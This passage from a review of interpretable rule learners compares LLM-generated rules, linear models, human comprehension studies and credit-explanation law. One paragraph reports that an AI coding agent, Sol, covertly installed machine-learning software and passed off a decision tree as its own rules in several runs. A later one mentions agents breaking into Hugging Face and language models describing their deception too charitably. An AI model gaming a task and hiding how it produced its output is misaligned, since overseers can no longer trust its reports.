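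*VALET* (Freitag, Cadigan and colleagues, 2022) lets one rule combine more kinds of information: words, spelling, grammar, and statistics gathered from a whole collection of documents. These statistics are close to what a linear model learns, but using them in rules still requires a method for choosing them.

*Learning Explainable Linguistic Expressions with Neural Inductive Logic Programming for Sentence Classification* (Sen, Danilevsky and colleagues, 2020) presents a neural network that learns logical rules for classifying sentences. The conditions in these rules come from a program that first analyses the language of each sentence. They report accuracy comparable to that of recurrent neural networks, which were a standard choice for text before transformers. This is encouraging for rules, because recurrent networks can use word order and context, which a weighted sum over single words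 can't.

Rule conditions about grammar depend on a parser, which makes its own mistakes. A rule about the subject of a verb is easy to read, but it fails whenever the parser picks the wrong subject. Someone checking a wrong answer has to look at the parser's output as well as the rule.

### Programs as rules

A programming language can express almost any condition, which leaves too many possible rules for a conventional search. Kumar, Cohen and Cohen (2026), in *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data*, have a language model write the rules instead. Their system, CLIPPER, keeps the outer loop of SLIPPER, a rule learner that William Cohen and Yoram Singer published in 1999. Each round works as follows:

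1. The program draws up to 100 training examples, favouring those with high weights, and shows them to the language model.
2. The model writes one rule as a short Python function.
3. The program runs the function on all the training examples. It adds up the weights of the positive examples that the rule covers (p) and of the negative ones (q).
4. If √p − √q is large enough, the program keeps the rule. Otherwise it adjusts the default, a constant that applies to every input.
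5. It lowers the weights of covered examples that the rule gets right and raises those of the ones it gets wrong, so that the next round concentrates on the mistakes.

The number of points that a rule contributes is

α = ½ · ln((p + ε) / (q + ε))

where ε is 1/(2n) for n training examples and prevents division by zero. In a run on the adult data with 250 examples, the model wrote "IF married AND at least 13 on the education scale AND working 40 hours or more AND aged 30 or over THEN high income". It had tried the rule without the age condition first, and found that adding it removed some negative examples without losing any positive ones. With p = 0.141, q = 0.016 and ε = 0.002, the rule gets ½ · ln(0.143/0.018), or about 1.04 points. Covered examples with low incomes then have their weights multiplied by e^1.04, or 2.8, and those with high incomes by 0.35.

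The finished classifier is a weighted rule set with a threshold of zero, and the language model plays no part once training is over.

Kumar and colleagues told the model to write only conjunctions for tabular data, so the tabular results compare ways of finding rules more than they compare rule languages. The table gives the average error in per cent on seven datasets.

| Training examples | 100 | 250 | 1,200 | 2,000 |
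|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLIPPER, searching all examples | 26.2 | 23.9 | 22.0 | 21.3 |
| CLIPPER, samples only | 24.8 | 23.2 | 22.5 | 22.4 |
| CLIPPER with hints | 25.1 | 23.2 | 21.7 | 21.6 |

SLIPPER's search supplies the hints, which are the best single condition for each feature. The language model is more accurate when data are scarce, but conventional search catches up as the amount of data grows. Part of the language model's advantage on small samples comes from general knowledge about things like education and income. When the researchers replaced the names of features and categories with meaningless codes, the model's error at 250 examples rose by 1.6 points on the same seven datasets.

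With 1,200 examples, two older methods did about as well as CLIPPER with hints, which had an average error of 21.7%. RuleFit had 21.8%, and a weighted sum of just 15 single thresholds had 21.7%. The main comparison leaves both out because it covers only rule learners, but they matter for judging whether CLIPPER improves on a simple sum. The experiments did not include plain logistic regression.

Kumar and colleagues also ran a version without weights, in which any rule that fires decides the class. With 2,000 examples, the language model's rules had an error of 22.4% without weights and 22.2% with them. The difference was larger for conventional search, at 22.6% against 21.3%. These figures help fill a gap left by the 2016 conversion, which had no published score for all-or-nothing rules. They suggest that dropping the weights raises the error by about a percentage point or less on small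 tables if the rules are good, although the weighted and unweighted versions also differ in how they choose each new rule.

The model did worse when asked for the whole classifier at once. With 1,200 examples, its error was 24.8%, compared with 22.4% when it wrote one rule per round with the same tools. More capable coding agents were better at writing a complete rule set. One of them, OpenAI's Sol, did best when it went against the spirit of the task by installing standard machine-learning software. It did this in 10 of 24 runs, and nothing in the finished rules showed where they had come from. In one case, it fitted a decision tree and copied out the branches as if-then rules. After the researchers forbade this, Sol's average error rose from 20.7% to 22.9%.

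### Words, patterns and Python

On text, CLIPPER can use simple word tests or regular expressions. A regular expression is a pattern of characters, such as "a number followed by '-year-old'". The table shows errors in per cent with 750 training examples. The five public datasets contain spam and short reviews. The other dataset contains abstracts of economics papers, and the task is to predict whether each paper uses machine learning.

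| Method | Five public datasets | Economics abstracts |
|---|---|---|
| SLIPPER, word tests | 26.0 | 8.4 |
| CLIPPER, word tests | 16.4 | 9.0 |
| CLIPPER, raw text and regular expressions | 14.8 | 6.9 |

On the public datasets, most of the improvement came from letting a language model choose the words, which lowered the error by 9.6 points. The more expressive rule language lowered it by another 1.6. A language model trained on a lot of text can classify "dreadful" as negative even if the word never occurs in the dataset's training examples, while conventional search needs several occurrences.

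Some of this advantage may come from the model having memorized the datasets, which have been online for years. The labels for the economics abstracts appeared only after the model's training ended. On that dataset, the advantage with word tests was four points with 50 examples but had disappeared by 750. The wider language still helped, by 2.1 points. SLIPPER also did oddly badly on YouTube spam, where its error rose to 34% as it got more data. Without that dataset, it trails CLIPPER on raw text by about eight points instead of eleven.

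Results were mixed on the harder task of identifying which of 55 medical calculators a patient's notes call for. With 220 training notes, CLIPPER, which used the full notes, had an accuracy of 23.9%, compared with 18.6% for SLIPPER, which used word tests. With about 870 notes, CLIPPER's lead was smaller, at 26.6% to 24.2%. With about 3,300, SLIPPER was more accurate, at 30.9% to CLIPPER's 28.5%.

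These experiments do not include a linear model over all the words. The older evidence from news stories and medical abstracts suggests that such a model would be a strong competitor, especially on the reviews, where CLIPPER still misclassifies about one in five.

Accuracy can depend heavily on the procedure used to produce the rules. Kumar and colleagues compared CLIPPER with RuleChef, another system in which a language model writes regular expressions, and gave both the same model and the same 200 customer questions to a bank. CLIPPER's error on new questions was 8.0% and RuleChef's was 39.7%. RuleChef usually ended up with one broad pattern for each type of question, and its patterns matched only about half of the questions.

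A rule can also return a value instead of a class. In another test, the rules had to extract values such as age, weight or sodium level from patients' notes. Kumar and colleagues compared regular expressions with unrestricted Python, and compared both with regular expressions they wrote with help from a much stronger model, Claude Fable 5.1.

| Rules | Precision | Recall | F1 | Notes with every value right |
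|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular expressions, learned | 96.3 | 86.0 | 90.8 | 77.4% |
| Python, learned | 96.1 | 91.4 | 93.7 | 87.0% |
| Regular expressions, written with Fable 5.1 | 97.0 | 93.7 | 95.3 | 91.0% |

Writing rules in Python raised recall by more than five points at nearly the same precision. Python can do things that a regular expression can't, such as arithmetic, because a regular expression can only copy text from the note or insert fixed words. For example, one Python rule finds a platelet count of "233 k/µL" and multiplies it by 1,000 to get the correct answer, 233,000.

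But the best results in the table come from regular expressions, so the narrower language did not cause the lower recall on these ten kinds of fact. A small model is apparently more likely to write a good Python function than a good regular expression. A better rule author or more attempts could have closed the gap without changing the language.

Rules written in Python are harder to check. The median rule had 12 lines and three if-tests, and the complete program for one kind of fact had about 80 lines. A programmer can follow that, but a nurse probably can't. A function can also contain an exception that is easy to miss and that wouldn't fit in a one-line rule. On tables the rule sets were shorter, with a median between 4.5 and 13.5 rules depending on the setting, though one run produced 74.

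### Rules in ordinary English

The most expressive rule language is English. In *RLIE* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a language model proposes rules such as "Headlines that frame content as a surprising outcome provoke curiosity". The model then applies each rule separately to every text and outputs +1 if the rule points to one class, −1 if it points to the other, and 0 if it doesn't apply. A logistic regression with L1 and L2 penalties learns a weight for each rule from these outputs.

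The system then selects the 20 training examples with the largest errors and prompts the model for five new or revised rules. It discards rules that apply to fewer than a fifth of the training texts and keeps at most ten. It stops when validation accuracy no longer improves.

Yang and colleagues tested RLIE on six tasks, using the language model DeepSeek-V3.2. They also gave the finished rules back to the model, with or without the learned weights, and had it make the predictions. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

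| Task | Model alone, no rules | Rules, logistic regression decides | Rules, model decides | Rules and weights, model decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 53.9 | 70.9 | 65.7 | 65.4 |
| Signs of stress in Reddit posts | 64.7 | 82.3 | 77.5 | 77.9 |
| Which headline gets more clicks | 61.2 | 67.0 | 66.9 | 65.2 |
| Highly cited papers | 62.5 | 64.6 | 60.4 | 55.2 |
| Text written by AI | 82.4 | 90.7 | 89.6 | 85.2 |
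| Which tweet gets more retweets | 63.5 | 65.7 | 64.4 | 62.5 |
| Average | 64.7 | 73.5 | 70.8 | 68.6 |

The rules raised average accuracy by nearly nine points over the model alone, but that model had seen no training data. HypoGeniC, an earlier method that also learns rules in English from examples, averaged about 67%. The citation figures are all multiples of 1/96, so the two-point lead on that task may be a difference of two answers.

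Letting the language model weigh the rules itself lowered the average by 2.7 points, and giving it the weights lowered the average by another two points. Even when the prompt also contained the logistic regression's answer, the model averaged only 71.7%, because it sometimes replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. Two other language models showed the same drop when given the weights. There is little reason to use a language model to add up ten numbers, though all three models date from 2025 and newer ones may handle numbers in a prompt better.

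Like CLIPPER's text experiments, RLIE's experiments lack a comparison with logistic regression over the words of the same texts. Detecting stress and detecting AI-written text seem like tasks where many weakly predictive words could add up to a strong signal, so RLIE might have little or no advantage over such a regression on them.

RLIE's finished models can be very small. The one for headlines kept three rules, with weights of 0.039 for surprise, 0.005 for relatability and zero for urgency. Ignoring the constant term, the model picks the more surprising headline and uses relatability only when surprise favors neither headline. Because the weights are so small, every predicted probability falls between 49% and 51%, although the method picks the right headline about two thirds of the time.

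These rules are easy to read but can't be applied with certainty, because whether a headline presents "a surprising outcome" is a matter of judgement. Here a language model with billions of parameters makes that judgement, and the reader can see which rule decided the case but not why the model applied it. The classifier also needs the language model for every new text, and replacing that model with a newer version could change the answers even if the rules stay the same.

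RLIE's prompts make this worse. For tweets, the prompt gives the model one rule and tells it to predict, on that basis, which tweet will get more retweets. The model can also use anything else it has learned about popular tweets, so its answer may depend little on the rule. A stricter prompt would have the model judge only whether the condition holds, for example which of two headlines is more surprising. Comparing the two prompts would show how much of the accuracy comes from the rules.

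An investigation cited by Kumar and colleagues shows why this can matter. In August 2026, the evaluator METR examined how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's researchers worked with AI agents to write simple regular expressions for sorting the messages. Elsewhere in the investigation, they found that language models tended to describe the agents' reasoning and deception too charitably. Regular expressions also miss messages, but a person can find out which ones by reading the pattern and rerunning it.

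## What readers and maintainers gain from rules

Losing accuracy is worthwhile only if people gain something from it. People can work through a few rules by hand more easily than a long sum, but experiments haven't shown that this makes them better at noticing a model's mistakes. The benefits are clearer for people who inspect a model before use or repair it afterwards.

### Working through a model by hand

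In *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule*, Huysmans and colleagues (2011) had people solve problems using decision tables, decision trees, ordinary if-then rules, and oblique rules, whose conditions compare a weighted sum with a threshold. A decision table is a grid that lists combinations of conditions next to their outcomes. People answered more accurately, faster and with more confidence with tables, and found them the easiest to use. Since a table can express the same classifier as a tree or a set of ordinary rules, changing the layout can help readers without making the classifier less accurate.

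A model's size also affects how easily people can follow it. Slack, Friedler and colleagues tested 1,000 people on decision trees, logistic regressions and small neural networks in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019). Participants worked out a model's answer for one input and then for a slightly changed one. The more operations a model needed, the longer people took and the more mistakes they made. They did better with trees and logistic regressions than with neural networks.

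The models had only two to five features. People given the logistic regression form had to calculate the final probability, if necessary by typing a formula into a search engine, although the sign of the total gives the answer. This extra step probably made weighted sums look harder than they are.

### Rules against weights

In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) compared rules and weights directly. They trained a neural network to classify wines or mushrooms from six features and explained it to 340 people. Some saw a decision tree with two or three levels, some a linear model with three or six weights, and the rest a mixture. Both kinds of explanation matched the network's answer in 90% of the cases shown. Participants predicted the network's answer in 40 cases, sometimes with the explanation hidden, and learned the right answer after each one.

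On mushrooms, people who could see the tree were right 78.7% of the time, compared with 65.6% for those who could see the weights. Hiding the tree lowered accuracy to 63.9%, while hiding the weights made no significant difference. On wine, people working from memory did better if they had learned the weights (72.3%) than if they had learned the tree (63.9%).

Bin Rawshan and colleagues conclude that weights are easier to remember. But people may have ignored the weights and learned from the feedback, and the study had no group without explanations to rule this out. Remembering the rules also matters less in an office where they stay on the screen.

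In another 40 cases, participants had to change one feature so that the network would give a different answer. On wine, they succeeded 43.6% of the time with weights and 26.8% with rules. People who had learned the tree tended to make small changes, perhaps just enough to cross one of its thresholds, but the network's boundary was often somewhere else. The thresholds would have been exact if the tree had been the classifier, so the result counts more against rules that explain another model than against rules that make the decisions.

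The researchers also excluded 300 people who failed a comprehension test, nearly half of the participants, so the results describe only people who could already read the displays.

People's opinions of explanations are weaker evidence than their performance when using them. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), a study of loan decisions, 12 participants called rule-based explanations useful and easy to understand, and eight called feature-based ones helpful. Bin Rawshan and colleagues note that such opinions often don't match the results of tests of understanding.

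### Noticing the model's mistakes

Being able to follow a model should help people see when it is wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated the prices of New York flats with the help of a linear model. The model used either two features or eight, and participants either saw its weights or saw only its predictions. The two-feature model was

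price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

The eight-feature model had nearly the same accuracy, and its rounded predictions were the same for almost every flat in the experiment. Differences in behaviour therefore came from how the researchers presented the model.

In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the two-feature model's weights were the best at predicting its output. Those who saw all eight weights did worse than even the groups that saw no weights. But people who understood the small model didn't follow it more closely on ordinary flats, although doing so would have improved their estimates.

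The researchers also included an invented flat with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The small model predicts a price of $1,516,000 because it adds $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. People who could see the weights corrected this error less than people who couldn't. A second experiment with 750 people and lower prices gave the same result.

In a third experiment, 1,000 people estimated every price before they saw the model, and the difference disappeared. In a fourth, with 800 people, it largely disappeared when a message warned them that the flat was unusual. Without the warning, people who saw the weights again did worse, even though there were only two. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the numbers distracted people from the flat itself.

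None of these experiments used rules, so a short rule might distract people less. However, the review *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) reports that rule-based explanations often make people rely more on a model's predictions, even when the predictions are wrong.

The readable model did help the researchers themselves, who noticed its large weight on bathrooms and used it to design a flat that the model would misprice. Someone looking for faults in a model may therefore gain more from seeing how it works than someone using it to judge individual cases.

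### Do shorter rules seem more plausible?

Rule learners are usually designed to favor short rules, partly because their designers assume that people prefer them. In *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018), Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim tested this assumption in five experiments with 390 online workers. In the first, workers chose the more plausible rule from each of 158 pairs. Each pair had a short rule and a longer one that covered a similar number of cases. A positive correlation in the table means that workers preferred the longer rule.

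| Subject of the rules | Pairs | Correlation with length | After testing workers on "and" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisonous and edible mushrooms | 10 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| Quality of life in cities | 36 | 0.20 | −0.03 |
| Traffic accidents by country | 80 | 0.05 | |
| Film ratings | 32 | −0.01 | |

Workers did not prefer short rules in any of the four subjects, and in two of them they preferred long ones. Part of this preference may come from misreading "and". In everyday English, "he invited friends and colleagues" doesn't mean that every guest was both. In a second experiment, the researchers added test questions to screen out workers who read rules this way. The preference for longer rules then disappeared for cities and weakened for mushrooms.

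With the extra questions, the share of workers who failed the entry test for the mushroom task rose from 13% to 44%. This is a problem for rules in general, because any rule with more than one condition depends on "and".

Readers also gave too little weight to sample size. When the researchers showed how often each film rule was right and how many films it covered, workers preferred rules with a higher success rate but ignored the number of films. A reader who judges this way will prefer a rule that was right on four out of four training examples to one that was right on 900 out of 1,000, even though the first result could easily be a coincidence.

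Experts can want more detail than a short rule gives. Fürnkranz and colleagues describe a 1993 study by Igor Kononenko in which doctors rejected the rules from a decision tree as too short. They preferred naive Bayes, which showed them a weight for every feature, sorted into evidence for and against the diagnosis. Fürnkranz and colleagues also describe a study in which 100 students found larger models easier to understand on data about labour agreements, but not on data about contact lenses. The researchers thought the students knew too little about lenses to use the detail. Preferences can also depend on profession, as Lumadjeng and colleagues found with financial rules.

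### Thousands of weights and thousands of rules

Zachary Lipton, in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), argues that a linear model isn't readable just because it is linear. One of his tests is whether a person could work through every step from the input and parameters to the prediction in a reasonable time. A model with thousands of weights fails this test, while a small neural network might pass. Lipton adds that individual weights can be misleading. In a model of flu risk, the weight for vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes features for old age or weak immunity.

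Thousands of rules would fail the same test. Lipton agrees that unwieldy rule lists and deep decision trees may be harder to follow than a compact network. Sirocchi and Verda (2025) note in *Enhancing interpretability of rule-based classifiers through feature graphs* that it becomes hard to see which features matter in sets of hundreds of rules.

However, Fürnkranz points out in *Towards Interpretable Rule Learning* that a single rule can explain a decision even when the rule set is large. This works best when any one firing rule is enough for a "yes". Even then, no single rule can explain a "no", because it means that no rule fired. In an ordered list, rule 600 applies only if none of the 599 before it did, and in a weighted set the reader has to add up the weights of all the rules that fired.

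A dense linear model offers a similar shortcut because absent words add nothing to the total. An email with 200 different words involves at most 200 weights, even if the vocabulary has 10,000 words. Rules can still take less work. Slack and colleagues count three operations for each branching in a decision tree and two more at the end, so a balanced tree with 1,024 leaves needs 32 operations per case, while the linear model needs about 200 additions for the email. Lipton's argument is therefore a good reason not to call a large linear model readable, but it doesn't show that rules and weights are equally hard to follow for a single case.

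### Rudin's case for readable models

Cynthia Rudin, in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), argues that important decisions should come from models that people can read from the start. An explanation of an unreadable model can't be completely faithful, because if it were, it could replace the model. An explanation that matches the model on 90% of cases is wrong about the other 10%, and the reader can't tell which cases those are. The wine experiment shows how this can go wrong.

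Rudin also denies that readable models must be less accurate when the data are structured and the features mean something. Her best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. On data from Florida, the following list was about as accurate:

- IF the defendant is male and aged 18 to 20 THEN predict arrest within two years.
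- ELSE IF the defendant is aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences THEN predict arrest.
- ELSE IF the defendant has more than three earlier offences THEN predict arrest.
- ELSE predict no arrest.

A defendant's lawyer can check the facts behind this list in a minute and can object to its use of sex and age. COMPAS can use more than a hundred inputs and its formula is secret, so even a typing error in one input can be hard to find.

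The main objection is that Rudin's claim about accuracy doesn't hold everywhere, and mistakes harm people too. Rules and linear models were about equally accurate on many tables, but a linear classifier beat rules by nearly 11 points on medical abstracts. A hospital that chose the rules there would misfile more abstracts, and the rules' readability hasn't been shown to help staff catch errors. Rudin's position is convincing for bail decisions, where a few rules match the alternative and outsiders have a right to challenge the result. It is much less convincing for sorting text. It also doesn't favor rules in particular, since a linear model with five whole-number weights is just as easy to inspect, and Rudin builds such models herself.

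### Why companies kept their rules

*Rule-based Information Extraction is Dead! Long Live Rule-based Information Extraction Systems!* (Laura Chiticariu, Yunyao Li and Frederick Reiss, 2013) compared research on extracting information from text with commercial products. Of 177 research papers from the previous ten years, only six relied on rules alone. Of 54 vendors, 45% used only rules, 22% combined rules with machine learning, and 33% used only machine learning. Among the large vendors, 67% used only rules.

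The three authors worked at IBM, which sold a rule-based system, but their explanation is plausible. Companies value rules because their staff can understand them, add what they know about the subject, and trace an error to its cause. Suppose a program that finds company names keeps marking "apple" as a company in recipes. An engineer can find the rule that caused the error, add "and not in a recipe", and rerun the tests that afternoon. With a learned model, the engineer may have to collect labelled recipes and retrain, which can change the answers for unrelated documents.

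Two students improved the converted biomedical rules in much this way, in an hour and without data. Edits get riskier as a set grows, because a new exception can block a case that another rule relied on. An engineer can also put a hand-written exception in front of a linear model, and some of the mixed systems may have done no more than that.

Chiticariu and colleagues also noted that the main drawback of rules is the tedious work of writing them. Language models have since reduced that work, as in the CLIPPER experiments, which may make rules even more attractive to companies that want to own and edit their classifiers. But language models can also extract information without rules, and we can't tell from the 2013 figures which change has mattered more.

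Newer claims tend not to include counts. Sirocchi and Verda write that most predictive systems in healthcare are still rule-based, but they give no figures. Verda also works for Rulex, a company that sells rule-learning software. They also say the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved only a few deep learning models. That seems out of date, because by 2025 the FDA's list of medical devices that use AI had more than 1,000 entries, most of them in radiology.

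Even a perfect survey of rule use would not prove that people understand the rules. A company may keep them because it has no labelled data, replacing an old system is expensive, or a customer's contract requires the same output every year. A survey would count a set of 5,000 rules as "rule-based" even if the people who wrote them have left and nobody dares to change them. To measure understanding, researchers would have to ask maintainers to predict what an edit will do and then check the predictions.

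### Reasons for refusing credit

Lenders have a legal reason to use models they can explain. Regulation B, which implements the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, gives applicants who are refused credit the right to know the specific main reasons. Telling them that their score was too low is not enough.

Many lenders use scorecards, and the official commentary on Regulation B describes how to get reasons from one. The lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for people who only just passed, and report the factors with the largest shortfalls. Here is an invented example:

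| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of credit limit in use | 10 | 45 | 35 |
| Missed payments | 20 | 45 | 25 |
| Years at current address | 12 | 20 | 8 |
| Income | 33 | 30 | −3 |

The main reasons are the first two factors, which account for 60 of the 65 missing points. The method works because a scorecard is a weighted sum, so lenders have no legal reason to prefer if-then rules to short linear models, though they do have one to avoid dense linear models. According to the commentary, more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant. If the shortfall were spread evenly over 1,000 features, four reasons would explain 0.4% of it.

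The duty to give reasons also requires little detail. A notice may give "length of residence" as a reason without saying whether the applicant had lived there for too short a time, so a lender can comply fully and still leave the applicant unsure what to change.

European law requires something closer to an explanation. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions, and lawyers have long argued over how much that includes. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that an Austrian customer who had been refused a mobile phone contract because of an automated credit check was entitled to an intelligible account of how the system had used their personal data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, so a company could not meet this duty by disclosing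 a million weights or several thousand rules.
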